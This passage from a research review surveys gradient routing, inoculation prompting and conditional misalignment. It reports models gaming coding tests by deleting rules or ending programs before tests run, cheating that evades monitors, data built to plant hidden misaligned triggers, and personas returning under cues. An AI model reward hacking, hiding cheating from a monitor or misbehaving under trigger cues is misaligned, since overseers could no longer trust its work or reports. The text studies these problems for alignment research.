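| Topic text updates the shared weights | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
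| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

All four scores rise together. Letting the shared weights learn from the topics improved the model even on other stories, but it also left more knowledge of each topic in the model after deletion. The three-parameter example has the same trade-off, which here appears in a trained language model. For the 800-million-parameter model, the researchers compromised by letting the shared weights learn from half of the specialized batches.

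#### Separating single articles

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) took a different approach to neighboring knowledge in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, published a month before GRAM. They let the shared neurons learn from everything and blocked no gradients. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of its six million articles as a separate source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title determined which 100 sinks were active whenever the model processed that article.

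The researchers expect a detail that appears in only one article to collect in that article's sinks. Training on every other article also changes the shared neurons and tends to overwrite the detail there, but far fewer articles change any particular sink. A fact that appears in many articles is reinforced often enough to remain in the shared neurons.

To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article. The model then lost most facts found only in the removed article but kept those that also appeared in other articles. What it remembered and forgot closely matched what a model retrained without the article did. Two gradient-based unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. The model also did about as well as an ordinary one on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% compared with 55.5%.

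This is the best evidence so far that a model can forget one source and retain what it learned from related ones. But retaining related knowledge also limits the method's use against dangerous knowledge. If twenty papers describe a hazardous procedure, removing one should leave the procedure in the shared neurons. To remove the procedure, a developer would have to define all twenty as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues used the seven Harry Potter books to show that larger sources can work. After deletion, the model relearned the books about as slowly as one that had never been trained on them, while fine-tuning reversed a standard unlearning method within 10 steps. Deletion requests that do not match a source defined in advance remain an open problem.

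### Can the knowledge come back?

A commenter on Nardo's post objected that gradients passing back through the reserved part would also store the knowledge in earlier layers. They gave a 63% probability that the rest of the network would still learn significantly more of the unwanted behavior than a model trained on filtered data. Selective Gradient Masking, published three months later, prevents this for labeled text by blocking updates to the shared weights in every layer. Those weights can still learn from unlabeled text, but the low leakage in the Spanish experiment is evidence against the objection, at least in small models.

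A more capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from what it still knows, or learn it from documents that a user supplies. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on the forum version of the post by Roland and colleagues. Someone replied that the question applies equally to data filtering, and that removal still helps because the user would have to supply a great deal of virology, which the developer could detect. That defense is reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it doesn't help once the weights are public, because the developer can no longer see what users type. It also mainly covers knowledge that arrives in the prompt. A model that can reason from ordinary biology to the missing steps needs no suspicious documents, and none of these experiments used a model able to attempt this.

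The GRAM models and the models in the experiments by Shilov and Ghosal and their colleagues were all trained only to predict text. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction training would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### From knowledge to conduct

Researchers have also used gradient routing to separate behaviors. In their 2024 work, Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to move around a grid of 25 squares, with a diamond in one square and a ghost in another. They wanted it to reach the diamond and avoid the ghost. However, the training process had data on which of the two the agent had reached for only some episodes, and the agent could tell in advance whether a square was under observation.

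The agent had two expert modules and a gate that combined them. When an observed episode ended at the diamond, only the diamond expert learned from it, and when it ended at the ghost, only the ghost expert did. Unobserved episodes updated the whole agent. The researchers then used only the diamond expert. With 5% of squares observed, it did about as well as the alternative methods did with six times as much observation. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid the ghost when it was observed and to go to a nearby ghost when it wasn't.

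*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that learn reward hacking. The method adds two adapters to a model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor looks for cheating during training. When it detects cheating in an attempt, only the adapter marked for deletion learns from that attempt. Both adapters learn from everything else. The monitor never changes the reward, so hiding its cheating earns the model no extra reward.

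In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote code to solve arithmetic puzzles and a test to check the answer. The monitor could detect only one kind of cheating, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalized this, the model stopped doing it and instead deleted one of the puzzle's rules from the test in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the model cheated in the detectable way in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

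This result does not depend on absorption, because the model hardly ever tried the undetectable kinds of cheating while the detectable kind was being rewarded. Experiments with a much smaller model are more informative about absorption. In some of them, the model cheated undetectably throughout training, and deletion still reduced that cheating. But Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak, and their exploratory measurements did not show the clear split between gradients that Shilov and colleagues had found.

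Deletion can also remove more than the training added. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of coding work, half of which contained cheating, and labeled only a fifth of the cheating examples. After the deletion, they explicitly told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never did, whereas the original model cheated on about 30% of them. The result comes from a single training run, and the researchers note that ignoring such an instruction is not always desirable.

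These experiments show that training can sometimes put bad conduct in a removable part of a model. Other researchers have explored this possibility with adapters that carry an unwanted trait. These experiments do not show that refusal or honesty can be put in a module, because the good behavior stayed in the part that the researchers kept. A refusal module would have to stay on, and concentrating refusal in one place would make it easy to delete.

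Conduct is also harder to label than knowledge. A classifier can mark a paper as virology from its subject, but whether an answer is honest depends on what the model knows and what the user asked. Honesty also has to work with knowledge stored throughout the model. A separate module can have effects that broad, since LoRA adapters trained on narrow bad advice changed answers on many other subjects. But Roland and colleagues count a virology module as successful when switching it off affects virology and little else. An honesty module would have to affect subjects absent from its training, and no experiment with knowledge modules tests for that.

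## Can fine-tuning teach one trait and leave another behind?

Gradient routing sorts whole training examples, but a single example can teach both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that is well documented but contains a security flaw. If most of the data looks like this, filtering out the flawed code also removes most of the good documentation. Selective generalization means getting a model to generalize the wanted traits in its training data but not the unwanted ones.

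In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) built a simple version of the problem. They took short math problems and had a language model rewrite the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used Spanish and capitals even in reply to unrelated requests. Because every example contains both traits, a developer who wants to keep only the capitals has to indicate that in some other way.

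Limiting all generalization would not help, because the capitals would then appear only in math answers. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that a method that does this can wrongly score well on some tests, such as those where the wanted trait is bad advice in one subject and the unwanted trait is its spread to others. They therefore tested pairs of traits that both generalize, and measured how much of each remained.

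### Where each method intervenes

KL regularization changes the loss. It adds a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on neutral text:

L = L_task + λ D_KL,

where D_KL measures the difference between the two models' predictions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer doesn't have to describe the unwanted trait. But the penalty also applies to the wanted one, since capitals in an ordinary conversation are as much a departure from the original model as Spanish is.

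Concept-ablation fine-tuning removes the directions that represent the unwanted concept from the model's activations throughout training, so the model cannot use that concept to reduce its loss. Nadaf removed the persona subspace in the same way, which eliminated both the narrow lesson and its generalization.

Three other methods supply the unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples, such as "You always speak in Spanish." Preventative steering adds a vector v for the trait to the activations h, giving h + εv, where ε sets the strength. An inoculation adapter is a LoRA adapter that already produces the unwanted trait. The developer keeps it frozen while training a second adapter on the data, then discards the first.

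### Why asking for a trait can prevent a model from learning it

Training changes the weights most where the model's predictions are wrong. Let p be the probability that the model continues an answer in Spanish, and let z be its internal score for doing so, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When the training answer is in Spanish, the loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to z is −(1 − p). If p is 0.01, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.99, and training pushes the score up strongly. If the prompt has already raised p to 0.95, the magnitude is only 0.05. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so the push toward them stays the same.

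| Trait | Push without the Spanish prompt | Push with the Spanish prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Capitals | 0.99 | 0.99 |

After training, the developer removes the prompt. By then the weights have changed a lot toward writing in capitals and very little toward writing in Spanish. Absorption in gradient routing works the same way, except that a reserved part of the model supplies the prediction instead of a prompt.

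Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express this for whole responses. Let π₀(y | x, C) be the original model's probability of response y to request x in context C, where C₀ is a neutral context and C_s adds the inoculation instruction. The instruction's contribution is

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀).

If the data make response y more likely than the original model does, we can treat the data as giving y an implicit reward r. Training on y in the inoculation context leaves a reward of r − βA, where β is a constant, because the instruction already accounts for βA.

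The security-course requests in Betley and colleagues' control data may have worked the same way. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on that data behaved much like models they had inoculated on purpose.

The developers of inoculation prompting did not all start with this explanation. In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about one of the original studies, a project member recalls a different theory, that a model learning bad behavior is still learning to follow instructions if the instructions permit that behavior. The commenter now thinks that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not have to strengthen a reward-hacking persona.

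### Experiments with inoculation prompts

The Spanish prompt worked as intended on GPT-4.1. After fine-tuning with the prompt, the model almost never used Spanish when the prompt was removed, but it still often used capitals. Fine-tuning with a prompt that asked for capitals had the opposite result. However, inoculating against Spanish also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less, though not a smaller Qwen model.

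Tan and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on an equal mix of Spanish and French answers. The model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the Spanish prompt to the Spanish half of the data, the model reliably answered in French.

They also tested inoculation on emergent misalignment, using datasets of insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. One instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced broad misalignment from all three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset, probably because the instruction described only the broad misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar effect in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong inoculation prompt lowered their misalignment from about 7% to between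 0.2% and 0.3%.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed data:

- Programming solutions that were hard-coded to pass one visible test. Trained on nothing but these, with either of the two best prompts, a small Qwen model solved more problems correctly than it had before training.
- Restaurant reviews in which a mention of the ambiance always went with a high rating. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that a model lost by relying on this pattern.
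- Math conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right, which taught the model to agree with users. Most prompts that told the model to treat the user as correct reduced this sycophancy.
- Persuasive but abusive replies from an online debating forum. Four of five prompts made the model's replies less abusive than a method that only added a safety instruction after training.

The method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked on the math data, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. A later study, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, rebuilt the math test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake. Preventing a model from learning to agree does not teach it to work out the right answer and contradict the user.

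Wichers and colleagues also found that the effect of inoculation may weaken with longer training. Inoculation increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behavior in two of the six models they tested.

### How well the evidence fits the explanation

If inoculation works by making the unwanted trait less surprising, prompts that elicit more of the trait before fine-tuning should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found that the correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.57 for reward hacking in one model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. But some prompts also worked on the Qwen model, which had not been trained to follow instructions and did not cheat when asked to.

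The content of the prompt matters too. In the insecure-code experiment, Tan and colleagues compared an instruction about subtle errors in code with a very similar one that didn't mention errors. Only the first reduced misalignment. In another experiment, they first taught a model that Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well against Spanish as a direct instruction. A matching prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

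In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the training signal itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on "evil" answers, using either inoculation prompts or preventative steering. To see what else the methods blocked, they also trained the model on a version of the data written entirely in capitals. The first two rows of the table come from that version, and the last two describe the original data before training began. In the bottom row, a positive number means training pushes the activations toward the evil direction.

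| | No defense | Inoculation prompts | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil behavior after training (0–100) | 91.9 | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| Capitals after training | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Loss on evil answers | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Push along the evil direction | 0.012 | 0.002 | −0.021 |

Inoculation prompts lowered the loss, as the explanation predicts, while neutral prompts raised it slightly. The drop is only about 9%, but the loss covers every word of an answer, including many that have nothing to do with being evil.

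Preventative steering raised the loss at this strength and still protected the model, so it must work at least partly in another way. The added vector can push the activations further in the evil direction than the data require. Training then compensates by moving the weights the other way, and that change remains after the vector is removed. Drake and Eberstadt suggested that training compensated in a similar way when they steered a model in the opposite direction.

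The two methods also differ when a model that is already evil is trained further on evil data. Compared with no defense, preventative steering lowered the evil score by 61 points, while the inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one point. Prompts that only reduce the push toward a trait do little once the model has learned it.

Grant and colleagues tested how much depends on this one direction by deleting the gradient's component along it. After the deletion, the model still became evil without a defense and stayed protected with inoculation prompts, so inoculation doesn't work mainly by blocking a single direction. The lower loss supports the broader explanation, but nobody has shown that it causes the protection.

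### Inoculation in production reinforcement learning

All the experiments so far used fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so it can discover ways to cheat that no one put in the data. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in coding environments that the company used to train its own models. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), models in that study that discovered reward hacks went on to behave badly in unrelated situations. Riché and colleagues cite the study's main finding on inoculation prompting, that it reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%.

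Jose and Stastny found a similar benefit in Llama-3.3-70B with the same additions to the prompt. Their environment contained 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, so a model could pass them only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

The spread that inoculation is meant to prevent does not always occur. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat, and sometimes found new ways of cheating, without becoming broadly misaligned. The results may differ because Anthropic's study also trained its models on synthetic documents, while this experiment used only reinforcement learning.

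Inoculation prompts can be more general in reinforcement learning than in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen, who worked on the study by Wichers and colleagues, notes that their prompts had to name the particular misbehavior, whereas Anthropic's general ones worked well. This may be because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers under the inoculation prompt, so the prompt has already made likely whatever form of cheating the model tries. When someone else wrote the answers, a vague prompt may not make their particular form of cheating any more likely.

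Generating answers under such a prompt can also lead the model to try cheating more often. A variant called recontextualization avoids this by generating answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, then training on them under a prompt that permits it.

Anthropic has also used inoculation outside that study, in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

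### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

A prompt can only supply a trait that the model is able and willing to show. To get around this limit, Riché and colleagues train the trait into an adapter. One of their experiments used reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to learn French without becoming broadly misaligned, and trained it in three stages:

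1. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary chat requests with severely misaligned answers.
2. They attached this adapter, froze it, and trained a new task adapter on the French sports advice.
3. They discarded the inoculation adapter and kept only the task adapter.

The resulting model was less misaligned than one trained with inoculation prompting and used French about as often. The inoculation adapter was trained on different requests than the task adapter, so a developer could reuse one inoculation adapter for several tasks. In six of the setups, training the inoculation adapter on requests that closely matched the task adapter's gave no clear advantage.

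Riché and colleagues tested nine setups across five model families. Three used traits that a prompt could not reliably produce. In one, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by 7 places, the second by 8, and so on, so that "un" becomes "bv". They wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not use the cipher on request. With inoculation adapters, the model learned to write in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the fine-tuning data contained no unencoded French words.

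On average across the nine setups, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than any of the other four methods, and KL regularization performed worst overall. But the results varied a lot between setups, and the confidence intervals for the averages were too wide to show how large the advantage is. The average also includes the three setups in which prompts were expected to fail, so it is less informative about traits that a prompt can produce.

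Two controls suggest that the adapter has to carry the unwanted trait. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, but it suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the adapter that carried it.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that an inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from its training. Riché and colleagues therefore looked for such triggers in three setups. They gave the models system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, used its key words harmlessly or mentioned the training subject, and collected 1,920 answers to general questions for each setup. Inoculation prompting left several strong triggers, while the plain adapter left none that the original model didn't already have.

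Riché and colleagues also had an automated auditor search for harmful behavior in 20 conversations with each model. They collected the 50 prompts that had worked best against each model and tested every model on all of them. These prompts did not make the models trained with the plain adapter significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers regard this as weak evidence, since a limited search can miss a trigger.

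### Why the wanted trait weakens too

The plain adapter retained less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. All three methods lose some of it, because the model learns the wanted trait while a prompt, vector or adapter is producing the unwanted one. The wanted trait can then come to depend on that addition, which the developer later removes.

Suppose the model's tendency to use capitals is w + c, where w applies in every context and c applies only when the inoculation prompt is present. If the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − w − c)². Both quantities start at zero and receive the same updates, so each reaches 0.5. When the developer removes the prompt, only w = 0.5 remains, which is half of the trait the model was supposed to keep.

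In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that even an irrelevant prompt, repeated on every training example, can keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. They call this effect conditionalization. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come from changing the prompt between training and testing. Varying the wording of the inoculation prompt across training examples restored the wanted trait, but it also brought back more of the unwanted one.

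Grant and colleagues found a smaller effect. Models trained with random or neutral prompts kept at least 95% of the evil behavior. But when the researchers tested models with a different system prompt, most of the evil behavior that had remained after inoculation disappeared. Conditionalization therefore seems to contribute, but it can't explain why relevant prompts protect so much better than irrelevant ones.

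Riché and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence with gates, which learn when to weaken the inoculation adapter. In simplified form, the activations receive

g(h) × (inoculation adapter) + (task adapter),

where g(h) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current activations h. In the complementary version, a second gate also weakens the task adapter where the inoculation adapter is strong. The gates recovered much of the wanted trait but gave up some of the protection.

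| Version | Suppression of the unwanted trait | Retention of the wanted trait | Leftover triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | Strongest | Lower than with prompts or preventative steering | None found |
| Gated adapter | Stronger than preventative steering | Similar to preventative steering | A few, weak |
| Complementary gates | Similar to preventative steering | Similar to ordinary training | Several, but weaker than with prompts |

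Another possible remedy is to include some examples that show capitals without the inoculation prompt. In the equation for capitals, these examples add a loss of ½(1 − w)². The total loss is then lowest when w = 1 and c = 0, so the trait no longer depends on the prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues use this approach in a method called stratified inoculation prompting. They pair a small set of clean examples, which contain the wanted trait but not the unwanted one, with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. All the other examples keep the inoculation prompt.

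In their main tests, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of training. Averaged over six setups, the models kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than with ordinary inoculation. They kept most of the wanted trait, nearly as much as after training on clean data alone. Repeating the same clean examples with the inoculation prompt attached helped less, so the varied prompts must account for part of the gain.

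The clean examples have to demonstrate the wanted trait. When the wanted trait was French and Dymkiewicz and colleagues used neutral answers as the clean examples, the model used hardly more French than before training. Mistaking mixed examples for clean ones made the unwanted trait much more common, while inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. A developer should therefore treat an example as clean only when there is little doubt that it is.

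Africa and Holmes compared several of these methods on reckless sports advice, using three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The wanted trait was a habit of adding historical background. The inoculation adapter eliminated that habit, a worse result than Riché and colleagues found on average. Stratified inoculation kept more of the habit than ordinary inoculation prompts did.

They also compared the gradient routing method of Ward and colleagues with their own method, which uses a newly trained token as the inoculation prompt and adds clean examples. Gradient routing suppressed unwanted traits better in 11 of 12 combinations of model and main task, but it sometimes lost more of the wanted trait. On sports advice, Gemma gave historical background, the wanted trait, in 13% of its answers after gradient routing and in 89% after their method. This is probably because gradient routing sends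 everything in a flagged example, including the wanted trait, to the part of the model that the developer will delete. In OLMo, however, gradient routing kept more of the wanted trait than their method did.

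## Does confinement remove a behavior or hide it behind a cue?

Developers use an inoculation prompt during training and leave it out afterwards. If the model then behaves well, it may never have learned the bad behavior, or it may have learned to show it only when something in a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues call the second possibility conditional misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, they looked for it after three remedies that had seemed to work on standard tests: diluting bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and rewording the training prompts to excuse the bad behavior.

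### Diluting bad data

In the first experiment, the training data came from thousands of recipes written by a language model. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, and no other recipe did. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models Betley's eight general questions in both ordinary and maritime versions.

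After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The rate was 1.4% for a question about a seafood dinner party, or about one answer, since the researchers sampled each question 100 times. They excluded answers that were recipes, so the misalignment had spread beyond cooking, but only where the sea or fish came up. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

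The second experiment diluted the insecure-code dataset with ordinary, helpful chat. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to tell the model to put its answer inside a Python string. With 20% insecure code, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1. With 90%, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. More dilution therefore reduced misalignment less than the standard questions suggested. Telling GPT-4o that the user was a professional Python programmer, as a real user might, also raised its rate, though by less.

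A small calculation shows why dilution can fail in this way. Let a model's tendency to misbehave be w on ordinary prompts and w + c on prompts with the cue. Every bad example contains the cue and pushes the tendency toward 1, while every good example lacks it and pushes the tendency toward 0. The total loss is

½(1 − w − c)² + ½w²,

which is zero when w = 0 and c = 1. The model then behaves perfectly without the cue and as badly as possible with it. Adding more good examples of the same kind doesn't change this solution, because none of them contains the cue.

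### Good training afterwards

A developer who discovers late that a model is misaligned might train it on good data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python-string prompt, the rate was about ten times higher, but only 0.41%. In the model they examined most closely, the misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions.

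This is a much better result than dilution gave, although the cue still had an effect. The calculation above implies a worse outcome, since chat examples without the cue should not change c. Later training probably weakens the cued behavior too, through the same interference that makes networks forget old tasks, whereas in a mixture the bad examples keep reinforcing it. The researchers did not measure whether the model still wrote insecure code. The speed of such repairs can also be misleading. Rao and colleagues traced one very fast recovery to a difference in answer length.

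Later training may work less well when the cue is a whole type of task. Dubiński and colleagues point to Anthropic's study of reward hacking in production training, in which safety training on chat removed misalignment in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Prompts that excuse the behavior

In the original insecure-code experiments, broad misalignment largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for the flawed code for a security course. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. They then wrapped each question in text about preparing materials for a class, including a statement that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. The misalignment rate rose to 7.1%, though GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with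 the same wrapper. Giving an innocent reason for the bad code therefore prevents misalignment in GPT-4.1 less completely than the original experiments suggested.

After training with inoculation prompts, a wider range of cues triggered the bad behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the model behaved well when they removed the prompt. But it gave misaligned answers when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI" or "a direct, honest assistant". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. Like the inoculation prompt, these benign prompts briefly state what the assistant is, but they mean nearly the opposite.

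Another experiment used 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Each of the 90 asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, models later gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when they saw this format. The researchers inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of them gave the name in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and models also gave the name at substantial rates with the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

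The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers, depending on the training run. This is weaker evidence than it looks that inoculation created a cue, because models without any inoculation gave the persona's name 69% of the time with the same prompt. With the inoculation prompt itself, the rate in models without inoculation was zero, so the training did create a new cue in that case.

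The wording of the inoculation prompt can narrow the range of cues that bring the behavior back. When the researchers instead told models to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person might have", the persona returned only with that prompt or close paraphrases. Benign cues can also have very little effect. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated one of the inoculation experiments in Qwen3-32B and found that only 3 of 721 answers with such a cue were misaligned, consistent with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues had reported for that model.

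### Answers the model wrote itself

Most of this training was off-policy, meaning that the model learned from answers that another model or a person wrote. In on-policy training, which includes most reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. If the inoculation prompt already leads the model to write the answers it is trained on, the model should have less left to learn, and so less should end up hidden behind a cue.

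Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately false answers to trivia questions. Training a model on exact copies of its usual answers would have taught it almost nothing, so they applied an arbitrary filter, in one case discarding every answer containing a word that began with "a". They also repeated the course experiments with on-policy data. The table shows misalignment on general questions when the prompt included the inoculation text or, for the course data, the classroom wrapper.

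| Model and training data | Another model's answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a course | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for a course | 11.6% | 0% |

On-policy data helped in most cases, but hardly at all in Qwen3-32B. With a different filter, Qwen's rate fell from 11.5% to 2.3%, so the result depends on how the data is filtered as well as on the model.

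A finer test supports the idea that the amount a model has left to learn matters. The researchers collected false answers from five models and sorted them into five sets, from most to least probable for the model being trained. With the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek's misalignment rose from 0.2% after training on the most probable answers to 8.7% after training on the fourth set. Qwen's rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. Without inoculation, neither model showed such a clear rise.

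Reasoning traces, the written steps a model produces before its answer, had a similarly uneven effect. DeepSeek's cued rate was 18.4% in the earlier experiment without reasoning. It fell to 3.1% when the model learned from false answers with their reasoning included, and to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the empty tags around it. The researchers suggest that the traces contain an innocent explanation for each false answer, such as that the user wants one. Qwen's rate was 17.0%, which was no improvement.

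Training on a model's own answers and reasoning may partly explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. But Anthropic tested its models without the inoculation prompt, so the results don't show how the models would have behaved with it.

### Any fixed prompt can become a cue

Riché and Warncke's work on conditionalization raises a problem for all such comparisons. Both wanted and unwanted traits can come to depend on any fixed prompt used only in training, even an irrelevant fact about the planet Venus.

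Riché and Warncke looked for this in seven setups taken from earlier inoculation studies. Irrelevant prompts weakened at least some traits in most of them, but in the experiment with Spanish and capitals they unexpectedly made both traits generalize better. Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, so that no exact wording was present throughout training. When they taught a model to write in French and in capitals while inoculating against capitals, rephrasing restored the French and the capitals stayed suppressed. In most other setups, the unwanted trait returned too. With insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in broad misalignment.

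The return of the unwanted trait is hard to interpret because the fixed prompt may have been suppressing everything, or the rephrased prompts may inoculate less well. A cleaner control is to train another model with an irrelevant fixed prompt and test it without that prompt. Suppose an unwanted trait appears in 90% of answers after ordinary training, 50% after training with an irrelevant prompt and 20% after inoculation. Only 30 of the 70 points of improvement would then be due to the content of the inoculation prompt.

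Desirable safety behaviors may be vulnerable in the same way. If a developer teaches honesty with the same system prompt in every example, the model could be less honest when a customer replaces that prompt.

### Testing inside, near and far from the boundary

A test of a confined behavior therefore needs prompts from at least three places. The recipe experiment provides an example of each.

| Position of the test prompt | Example | What the answers show |
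|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | A request for a baked cod recipe | Whether the model still has the narrow behavior |
| Near it | A user who is bored on a fishing trip | Whether the cue brings out broader misbehavior |
| Far from it | A user who is bored on a road trip | Whether the misbehavior appears without the cue |

Far prompts alone are a poor way to find a conditional failure, even in large numbers. Suppose a cue causes misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, as the Python-string prompt did in GPT-4o, and occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts. A test with 10,000 random prompts would have only about a 20% chance of catching a failure caused by the cue, while a test with 20 prompts that all contain it would have over a 99% chance. Testers should also run each prompt on the original model, because some prompts cause bad behavior without any fine-tuning.

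It is hard to know which prompts to write. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone who hasn't seen the bad training data would guess the cues, and searching all possible prompts isn't practical. The kinds of prompts Riché and colleagues used to look for triggers are a reasonable starting point when the inoculation prompt is known.

How closely a prompt's wording matches the inoculation prompt doesn't reliably predict whether it will bring a behavior back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against misalignment and, separately, against capitals. In the 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment averaged 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt used in training. The researchers then tried many other prompts and compared two ways of predicting which would bring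 the behavior back. One measured how similar a prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt, and the other compared the model's activations, taken just before it answered, with their average on the training examples.

The rank correlation with misalignment in the two models was 0.89 and 0.77 using activations, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 using text. For capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 using activations and slightly negative using text. A developer could use activations to choose which candidate prompts to test first. The method still requires the training examples and a list of candidates that includes the important cues. The evidence is also correlational.

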